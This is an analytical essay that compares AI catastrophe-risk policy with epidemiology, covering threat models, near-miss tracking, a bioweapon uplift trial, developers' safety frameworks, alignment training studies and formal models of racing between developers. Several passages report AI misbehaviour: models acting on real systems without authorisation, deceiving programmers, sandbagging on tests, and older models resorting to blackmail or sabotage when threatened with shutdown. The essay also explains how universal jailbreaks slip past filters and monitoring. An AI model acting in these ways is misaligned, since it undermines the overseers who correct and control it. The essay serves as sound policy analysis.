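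Almost all AI users are harmless, so a developer who tries to pick out the dangerous ones has the same problem as the doctors who tried to predict suicides. Sri Lanka's pesticide bans, which withheld a means of suicide from everyone, may be a better model. AI also puts people other than its users at risk, and most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would be bystanders. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personal exposure, which is direct use of AI, from ambient exposure, which reaches people who never use it, such as a patient whose insurance claim an algorithm decides.

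The comparison with disease prevention fits the funder's choice best if the population is the set of possible scenarios. Working on the most likely threats is then the high-risk strategy, and lowering the probability of all scenarios is the population strategy. But there is no natural way to count scenarios. One analyst might list AI-assisted bioweapons as a single scenario with a 1% probability. Another might split it into ten scenarios, one for each pathogen, with a probability of 0.1% each. The second list seems to contain many small risks instead of one large one, although the danger is the same. Only a threat's share of the total probability matters, and estimating that share takes judgement.

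*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six broad risks in two ways. It maps each risk's path from hazard to harm, to find measures specific to that risk. It also lists features that several risks share, to find measures that apply more widely. For example, checking customers' identities could help against any deliberate misuse.

Hospitals that use AI have a similar problem choosing a unit. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a hospital could measure harm per AI output, per decision a clinician makes with AI advice, or per patient visit. Each choice gives a different rate for the same injuries and implies a different view of who is responsible.

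The medical evidence is about people, who may decline check-ups or stop taking their tablets. It applies fairly well to AI developers and users, who can also refuse to cooperate, but badly to threat scenarios, even though the comparison with scenarios is closest to the funder's choice between specific threats and broad risk factors.

### Coverage and causal paths

Rose asked who should receive an intervention, while a funder choosing between threats and risk factors mainly asks which causal paths to block. As in injury prevention, an intervention can have many recipients but block few causal paths, or the reverse.

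| | Cuts one causal path | Cuts many causal paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers a few actors** | Health: statins for high-risk patients. AI: bioweapon safeguards at one developer | Health: help with quitting for heavy smokers. AI: audits of the largest developers |
| **Covers everyone** | Health: limits on salt in food. AI: screening of all DNA orders for dangerous sequences | Health: a tobacco tax. AI: a binding international agreement on AI development |

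Smoking is in the right-hand column because it causes lung cancer, heart disease and chronic lung disease, so a person who quits lowers several risks at once. Statins work mainly by lowering cholesterol, and salt limits by lowering blood pressure. The division between the columns is a matter of degree, since lower blood pressure prevents strokes as well as heart attacks.

Many successful population strategies covered a whole country but blocked only one path to disease, so their success does not by itself support work on a broad risk factor such as racing between AI developers. The nearest AI counterpart to England's gradual cuts in salt is universal screening of DNA orders, which targets a named threat. Tobacco control is a better precedent for work on risk factors. But researchers had measured how much smoking contributed to each disease before governments acted, and nobody has comparable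 figures for racing or weak oversight.

### Few developers and determined attackers

Under the break-even rule, targeting does better when the target group accounts for a large share of cases. Suppose that five developers account for 90% of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that compulsory audits would cut the risk from each by 20%. The audits would lower the total by 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. A measure covering every AI company would have to cut the risk from each by more than 18% to do better. In the British project that Rose cited, by contrast, the men at highest risk had only 12% of the heart attacks.

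This is a strong reason to target a few developers, but it doesn't justify targeting only a few threats, since audits of five companies could cover model theft, careless testing and weak safeguards together.

The concentration may also not last. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists ways for advanced capabilities to spread beyond the companies with the most computing power, including smaller models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once capabilities spread, targeting gets much harder. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares driverless cars with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. After one of Uber's driverless test cars killed someone in 2018, the company suspended all its autonomous driving. Nobody could halt deepfakes in the same way, because people had already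 copied the software thousands of times.

AI misuse also differs from heart disease because attackers can adapt. Preventing a heart attack in one patient doesn't make one more likely in another, but an attacker who finds one AI model well guarded can try a different one. Suppose that three models would be equally useful to a terrorist group. Safeguards on one or two of them might achieve very little, while safeguards on all three could deny the group any help. The break-even rule assumes that benefits grow in proportion to coverage, but in this case nearly all of the benefit comes from covering the last model.

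How much this matters depends on how easily attackers can switch methods. Most people in a suicidal crisis didn't seem to switch when a common method became unavailable, but those crises are usually short. A group that spends months planning an attack has time to look for alternatives. Some attackers will still be careless or unskilled, so safeguards that cover only some methods have some value. AI systems might adapt too. A system capable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might learn to avoid the checks it had discovered.

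Attackers' ability to adapt is a reason to cover each path widely. It is also some reason to block several paths, since an attacker who can't make a virus might turn to hacking instead. It is not a particularly strong reason to work on reducing racing between AI developers, because a slower race would give them more time to build safeguards but wouldn't stop an attacker by itself.

### When one case is too many

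Rose counted cases averted. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so for AI we have to measure how much the work lowers its probability. The arithmetic is almost the same as long as the probabilities are small. Ten independent threats with a 1% chance each give a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the 10% you get by adding them up. The break-even rule therefore still works if you replace cases with probability.

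Extinction would leave humanity no chance to learn from the first case. A health service can try a programme, count the deaths and change course, and humanity could learn even from a terrible pandemic that it survived.

Neither broad nor targeted measures reduce the risk to zero, so even if a single case is unacceptable, it doesn't follow that only the broadest measures will do. The severity of the harm is a reason to spend more and to act on weaker evidence than a doctor would accept, but it doesn't determine which measures to fund. Acting on weak evidence can also cause harm, as it did to patients who took clofibrate.

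### A cause that every developer shares

Suppose every frontier developer is racing, and a researcher compares them to find out why some have more safety failures than others. She might find that the safer companies have larger security teams and managers who listen to bad news. Those findings could be correct and useful, but racing would not show up in her results because it would be the same at every company. Cigarettes would not show up in a study of lung cancer either if everyone smoked twenty a day.

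The epidemiologist Michael Marmot gives an example in which the two kinds of comparison lead to different policies. In a village with a dirty water supply, a study of individual children might find that those whose families boil their water are healthier, which suggests advising everyone to boil water. Comparing that village with one that has clean water suggests building a better supply instead. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot 2001) also reports that a cause can be very important while explaining little about who falls ill. Among London civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. So a weak link between how hard a company races and how many failures it has would not prove that racing is harmless.

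It wouldn't prove that racing is harmful either. In this research, a cause that affects every developer equally would look the same as a cause that has no effect. Rose could get around this problem by comparing Finland with Japan, but there is no second world to study in which companies built the same technology without competing. The North Karelia project had a neighbouring province for comparison, and even that wasn't enough to settle what the project had achieved.

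Researchers do have some substitutes. Competitive pressure varies over time, so they could check whether a company shortens its safety tests when a rival is about to release a model. They could also check whether competition has weakened safety in other industries, such as aviation. Comparisons between industries resemble Rose's comparison of towns with hard and soft water, because industries also differ in many other ways. Such comparisons can make an effect of racing more or less plausible, but researchers can't use them to estimate how large it is for AI.

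Parikh and colleagues suggest that researchers can also use policy changes as natural experiments, by measuring what happens to people's health when a government regulates AI or a platform changes its safety filters. They identify two obstacles. One person's use of AI can change what an algorithm shows to other people, so the comparison group may be exposed too, and the models themselves change between measurements. Studies of racing between AI developers would have the same difficulties. If one developer slowed down, its rivals might relax or might speed up to take its customers, and either response would make them a poor comparison group.

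### Near-misses

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind debated here, so there is no observed rate of such catastrophes to lower. Nuclear safety has a similar problem, because severe reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to judge a safety policy by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has therefore studied near-misses since 1979, according to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004).

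Its analysts take a real event, such as a pump failure, and match it to accident sequences in a model of the plant, as NRC (1999) describes. They then calculate the probability that the event would have led to severe reactor core damage if other equipment had also failed. The NRC calls an event a significant precursor if that probability is at least one in 1,000, and it aims for none in a year. Suppose a country's reactors had 20 such events a year, each with a probability of exactly one in 1,000. The expected number of accidents would be about 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years, even if no accident had ever happened.

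The same approach could show whether a slower race had made AI safer. But the nuclear analysts can quantify a near-miss only because they have a list of accident sequences and know which steps remained. For AI, that list would consist of threat models, so people who work on risk factors need detailed work on specific threats to measure their results. AI near-misses could in turn expose mistakes in the threat models, much as the NRC uses nuclear near-misses as a partial check on the accident scenarios that its models predict.

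The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes several incidents in which frontier models broke through the limits on their work and acted on real systems without authorisation. Eastern Eye (2026), a British newspaper, reports that an observatory run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026. The observatory relies on posts about incidents on X, mostly from software developers, so it probably misses many incidents elsewhere.

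Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), researchers at the same centre, argue in *Scheming in the wild* that such records are necessary because laboratory tests can produce behaviour that might never occur in ordinary use. According to Common Dreams, a news site, the researchers regard hundreds of mostly low-stakes deceptions as precursors of something worse. They may be right, but nobody can yet calculate the probability that a model willing to mislead a programmer about a small task would go on to resist human control. Nuclear engineers can make that kind of calculation because they know roughly what else has to fail before a reactor core melts.

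Few laws require companies to report near-misses, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking them. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. California's law covers one important kind of earlier warning, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Companies also have a reason not to disclose incidents because, according to the AI Incident Database, a record of harm can help someone sue them.

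### Proposals for an epidemiology of AI

Several groups have recently tried to apply the methods of epidemiology to less serious harms, which are common enough to count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, start from the fact that a count of incidents mixes three quantities:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported.

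American users had an estimated 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from an estimated 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60% to 33% of the total. A regulator who saw only the number of harmful responses would conclude that chatbots were getting worse.

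Those figures are rough, because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to every chatbot. Their uncertainty model gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. They also acknowledge that the method works poorly for deliberate attacks, since attackers don't disclose their activity and failed attempts go unreported. They could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they don't expect to discover new ways AI could cause harm with this method.

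Abraham and colleagues propose sorting each type of incident into one of six phases, from no known cases through rapid growth to rare and under control. They tested the idea on driverless cars in California, where companies must report every collision. Incidents in a database built from news reports correlated only weakly with the official collisions (0.12). Months fell in the same phase in both sources 15% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Abraham and colleagues conclude that expert panels should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. They illustrated this with their own reading of the database but did not test an independent panel.

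In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) proposes using one AI model to score the advice that other models give to professionals such as doctors, then looking for patterns that predict bad outcomes. Tempest-Walters calls this an analogy with epidemiology rather than a form of it, because the model doing the scoring is the same kind of system as the models it scores. In a trial run on 19 rheumatology cases, the model's scores were fairly consistent when it repeated them. But it rated GPT-4's reasoning as better supported by evidence than a specialist board's, apparently because the specialists relied on knowledge that wasn't in the guideline the model was using. No one has yet tested whether the scores predict harm to patients.

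Parikh and colleagues want studies that follow large groups of people for years. Most experiments so far have tested a single task over a short time, which they compare to studying diet by measuring one meal. They present their proposal as a research agenda, and some of the causal roles they suggest for AI are still hypotheses.

All of these proposals concern harms that happen often. Abraham and colleagues suggest that responding to them quickly could also prevent catastrophes, because less serious incidents may come before serious ones. This is plausible for driverless cars, where the same faulty sensor could cause a scraped door or a death. It is less plausible for bioweapons, because there may be no earlier incidents if a group succeeds on its first attempt.

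## How does work on named AI threats operate, and how well does it do?

Waiting for a bioweapons attack to learn whether an AI model could assist one would be too dangerous, so developers try to find out in advance. Most of the largest developers follow roughly the same procedure. They write a threat model, identify the step where most would-be attackers fail, and test whether AI gets people past it. They also decide beforehand what level of capability would be dangerous. If a model exceeds that threshold, the company is supposed to add stronger safeguards before releasing it.

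### Finding the bottleneck

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has published a threat model for biological and chemical weapons. It has four points at which a safeguard could stop an attacker: planning, getting round controls, obtaining materials and learning the methods. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rank it among the most detailed that any developer has released.

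AI help with an easy step adds little risk. Suppose 100 people try to make a pathogen, 90 find adequate instructions, and 5 of those 90 have the skill to carry them out. If a model gave perfect instructions to all 100, 5 or 6 would succeed. If it instead coached people through the laboratory work so well that half of the 90 succeeded, the number would rise to 45.

We can't tell from written tests which of these models we have. The best models already outperform experts on written questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. But much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up only through practice, such as how to keep a dish of cells uncontaminated.

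### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was a harmless kind used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them any biology, and they had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

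The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous questions, so the trial measured the models' capabilities without that filtering.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

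Nine successes are too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so AI could have raised it from 6.6% to as much as 17%. The AI group mostly did better on more sensitive measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Overall, AI most likely provided a modest benefit.

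The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Participants struggled to assemble DNA, however, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could close this gap in knowledge. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that hands-on skill was a bottleneck too. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with one today.

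Even so, few other claims about AI catastrophe have had a test like this. A researcher who thinks chatbots give novices the skills of a virologist can state that claim precisely enough for a test to disprove it.

### Setting a threshold

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The company compared what that person could do, given funding and up to a year, with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. The higher threshold was for models that could help states, for example by bringing a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme.

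The trial by Hong and colleagues comes close to the comparison that the lower threshold calls for, but a company could not use the results to determine whether a model had met that threshold, because the policy did not specify how much help is "significant". A 1.4-fold increase might or might not count. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers similarly rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would be meaningful.

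By late 2026 Anthropic's lower threshold covered known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and its higher one covered novel kinds. In September 2026 the company released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, or safety report, that treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

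A developer can leave time to prepare safeguards by watching for an ability that should appear before the dangerous one. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic assumed that a model was below the threshold for automating AI research as long as the model couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Such a warning works if ability grows steadily. If a single new model passes both the warning level and the threshold, the company learns of both at once. It could still delay the release if the tests measured the ability correctly, but it would already have trained a dangerous model that someone might try to steal.

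Frequent testing reduces the risk of such a surprise, but seven of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied made little or no commitment about how often they would test. Models may also learn to perform badly on purpose when they recognise a test (known as sandbagging), in which case more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

### Safeguards and the release decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its 2025 versions, allowed the company to release a model that was far enough below the policy's capability thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, the company first had to put the required safeguards in place and check that the model didn't need stronger ones. The safeguards included security to prevent theft of the model, and filters and monitoring to prevent misuse.

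Filters and monitoring work best together. If a filter lets through one in 100 cleverly disguised requests and an attacker needs 20 answers, he would have to make about 2,000 attempts, and the company could use the roughly 1,980 blocked requests to identify him. But if he discovers a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter every time, he needs only 20 attempts and leaves no blocked requests for the company to notice. To show that its safeguards were adequate, a company could therefore publish a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None of the twelve developers had committed to a measurable standard of that kind.

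This procedure suits misuse better than loss of control. A company can describe a bioweapons attacker and list the obstacles to put in their way, but the frameworks mostly address a model that pursues its own goals by describing research the company hopes to do. Stelling and colleagues gave measures against loss of control a median score of 6%, the lowest for any kind of safeguard they assessed.

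### Threat lists in law

Lawmakers have largely adopted the same approach. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

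California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also arise in one of three ways: a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

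Named threats make it easy for regulators to assign duties. An official can ask a company what it found when it tested whether a particular model would help users with pathogens, but would find it much harder to ask one company what it had done about the pace of the whole industry.

California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to promise little. If a company writes that it "may" let outsiders test its safeguards, rather than that it "will", it does not break a promise by refusing.

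### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could improve a lot without developing new practices.

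The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which can differ from what they do. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. Meta scored 21%, slightly above Google DeepMind's 20%. AI Lab Watch's rating, which also considered research and published test results, put Google DeepMind far ahead. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A low score is good evidence that outsiders can't predict what a company will do, but weak evidence that its tests are bad.

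Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, included an unusually demanding promise to make "a compelling case" that the company had not overlooked any threat model carrying a substantial amount of risk. Tests can show whether a model is able to help with the threats on a list, but they cannot show that the list is complete. Stelling and colleagues gave the company some credit for the attempt, but found that it had published neither its list of scenarios nor its method for compiling one. They scored it zero for finding unknown risks before release.

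*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a partial remedy. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's checklist advises developers to mark every step that assumes they have identified all the relevant cases. Critics can then see which assumptions to challenge. The checklist also advises developers to include at least one threat "that nobody is talking about in the literature".

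Companies can also move their thresholds, and several have done so:

- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Its next version referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".
- xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability.
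- Anthropic weakened its rules on which insiders its security had to withstand, one week before it released Claude Opus 4, a model that needed that level of security.

Some revisions are justified, since the first thresholds were guesses about abilities that no model had yet. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause development on its own, but it also explained its reasons at length. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, in Anthropic's words "to better track the threat model of concern". That may well be an improvement. The difficulty is that the company that decides where the line should be also earns money from models that stay below it. (Several frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards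 if its rivals lack them, which is a matter of racing.)

### Putting numbers on threat models

A threshold would be harder to move if it were based on an estimate of risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as both describing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. They criticise most AI work for doing only one of the two. For example, a company that reports a model's score on a biology test has measured a possible source of danger but hasn't estimated the risk.

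Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about hacking in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They compared developers' thresholds for cyberattacks and found that many were only weakly connected to evidence. To fix this, they propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. New evidence about one part of the diagram changes the estimates for the others.

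The basic calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose, for illustration, that a company starts with a 20% chance that its model gives novices real help with a pathogen. The model then beats experts on a written test. The company thinks that this would happen 90% of the time if the help is real and 30% of the time if it isn't, because a model can know a lot of biology without being useful at the bench. The chance that the help is real rises to:

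(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%.

Next, a small laboratory trial finds no significant difference between people with and without the model. If such a trial would miss a real effect half the time, and would correctly find nothing 95% of the time when there is no effect, the chance drops to 28%. The company should include both the written test and the trial in its estimate, even though they appeared to contradict each other, and should end up slightly more worried than when it began.

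Another difficulty with longer threat models is that their steps are seldom independent, which Touzet and colleagues say existing estimates often overlook. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests how much this can matter. If AI made success at each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely, it would make completing all three 1.42³, or about 2.9, times as likely. The trial's estimate for completing the three core tasks was 1.32. Differences in the tasks' difficulty explain part of the gap, but people who are good at one laboratory task also tend to be good at others.

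Jackson and colleagues apply their method to phishing, which they break into measurable factors such as how convincing the messages are, how well they suit each victim and how many an attacker can send. Phishing happens every day, so there is plenty of data to correct bad estimates. A model of an engineered pandemic would depend mostly on expert judgement. Careful methods for collecting that judgement can show how uncertain it is, but they can't remove the uncertainty.

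Touzet and colleagues also found that five other fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, all combine probabilities with firm guarantees about the worst events. An engineer can guarantee some properties of a reactor because people designed its parts. Developers train AI models on data instead of designing them piece by piece, and can't yet offer comparable guarantees.

### Do narrow fixes spread?

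Work on one threat would be worth more if it also helped with others. Much of the evidence on this comes from alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Researchers can retrain a model and retest it within hours or days.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a known fault in older Anthropic models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which engineers were about to shut the model down. The obvious remedy, training on roughly 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15% of test cases. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

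But training on cases that resembled the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits that put the model in other kinds of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes a warning sign and leaves most of the problem in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

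Material that resembled the test less worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice but is never tempted to do anything wrong itself. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations improved the test score as much as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the company's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

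Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents describing a model's intended values influence the effect of later training. They first trained two models on documents that described different intended values for each, then gave both the same alignment training. The two models ended up with different values.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made narrow fixes work more broadly. They had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, the agents tried to improve the results of three to five different tests at once. The scoring used a geometric mean, which multiplies the improvements together before taking a root, so the agents had to find methods that worked on every test. A method that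 closed half of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third would get zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on another test that the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over. This agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found. A fix developed on a single test tends to work only on that test, while varied training can reduce the same fault in new settings.

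An advantage of this work is its speed. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and on average the agents needed 6.4 hours to beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Someone who tries to slow the race between companies might wait years to learn whether they had succeeded.

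Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out, though, that their agents can do nothing about a fault that has no test, and that some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Reducing one fault can also make another worse, so when they used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they worked on all ten faults together and rejected any change that significantly worsened one of them. The resulting model scored 65% on their audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training.

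These experiments don't show that work on one threat protects against a different one. Better ethical training might make a model less likely to deceive its developer and less willing to help a terrorist, but it wouldn't protect against a terrorist who had stolen the model and retrained it.

### Routes that stay open

Threat models can go out of date quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations within a month. A threat model based on that case would feature an amateur who directs the AI throughout. By that November, Anthropic had reported a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Safeguards designed to detect beginners would not have been aimed at this group.

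Attackers can also go to a company with weaker safeguards, because a group that wants help with a virus only needs a model that is good enough and doesn't refuse. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Six of them, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still hadn't when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

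Safeguards at the leading companies may therefore protect against a new ability only until a model with weaker safeguards has it too. The delay is still valuable if governments use it to build defences that don't depend on any AI company, such as screening DNA orders and preparing to make vaccines quickly.

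## Does racing make AI more dangerous, and can it be reduced?

Safeguards take staff, computing power and time that a company could instead use to build a better model. The argument that racing increases the temptation to do so began as theory, and it depends on specific assumptions about how a race works.

### How a race can erode safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

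A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all of them have chosen the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*. Winning is worth *s × e* more to it than losing to a rival who is equally safe. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss:

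*s × e / µ* = 1/*n*, so *s = µ / (e × n)*.

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ/(en)*, or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. It rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as *µ* grows, because cutting corners then helps a team little compared with skill.

The answer changes if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x / (en − e + 1)*, up to a maximum of 1. As long as *µ* is below *en − e + 1*, the probability of disaster is:

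1 − *µn* / ((*n* + 1)(*en − e* + 1)).

If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. It chooses *s = Δ/e*, again up to 1. The probability of disaster is then:

1 − *µ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ − e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*),

without the last term if *µ* is less than *e*. Setting *µ* to 1 gives these results:

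| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Rules that make developers publish their models' capabilities could therefore make the race more dangerous, because rivals also learn where they stand.

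However, adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If *µ* is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 2.1% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win without taking risks.

The teams in this model can together make a disaster likely even though none of them is reckless or mistaken about the danger. But the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that only the winner matters. Some safety work also improves the product, such as preventing an AI agent from deleting customers' files, and a race gives companies no reason to neglect that work. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real developers, so we can't use the percentages to judge how dangerous the present race is.

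### Why a company would refuse to slow down

A newer model, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), separates a company's reasons for going fast. It follows three companies from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to lower the risk for a company to accept the delay.

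The answer is 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger in each month. (A cumulative hazard of 12% means a probability of catastrophe of about 11%.) With *N* companies, a monthly discount rate *r*, a contest sensitivity *κ* and a prize that makes up a share *π* of the industry's value, the formula is:

*Nr + κ(N − 1)π* = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

The total has three parts:

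- 0.25 points come from wanting the money sooner.
- 0.50 points come from ignoring the losses that a catastrophe would inflict on the other two companies.
- 7.5 points come from the better odds of beating them to a commercial prize.

A rule binding all three companies equally would remove the last two parts, because no company could get ahead by speeding up. In the model, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while companies under the best common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance.

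These figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5 points are the remainder after the other two parts, so they aren't independent evidence that commercial rivalry is the main cause.

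The split also depends on the order of the calculation and the assumed risk at full speed. If that risk is 75%, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. If the risk is 25%, the average falls to 44%, and the whole gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below a risk of about 12%, these numbers don't apply, because no strength of contest produces the assumed speed.

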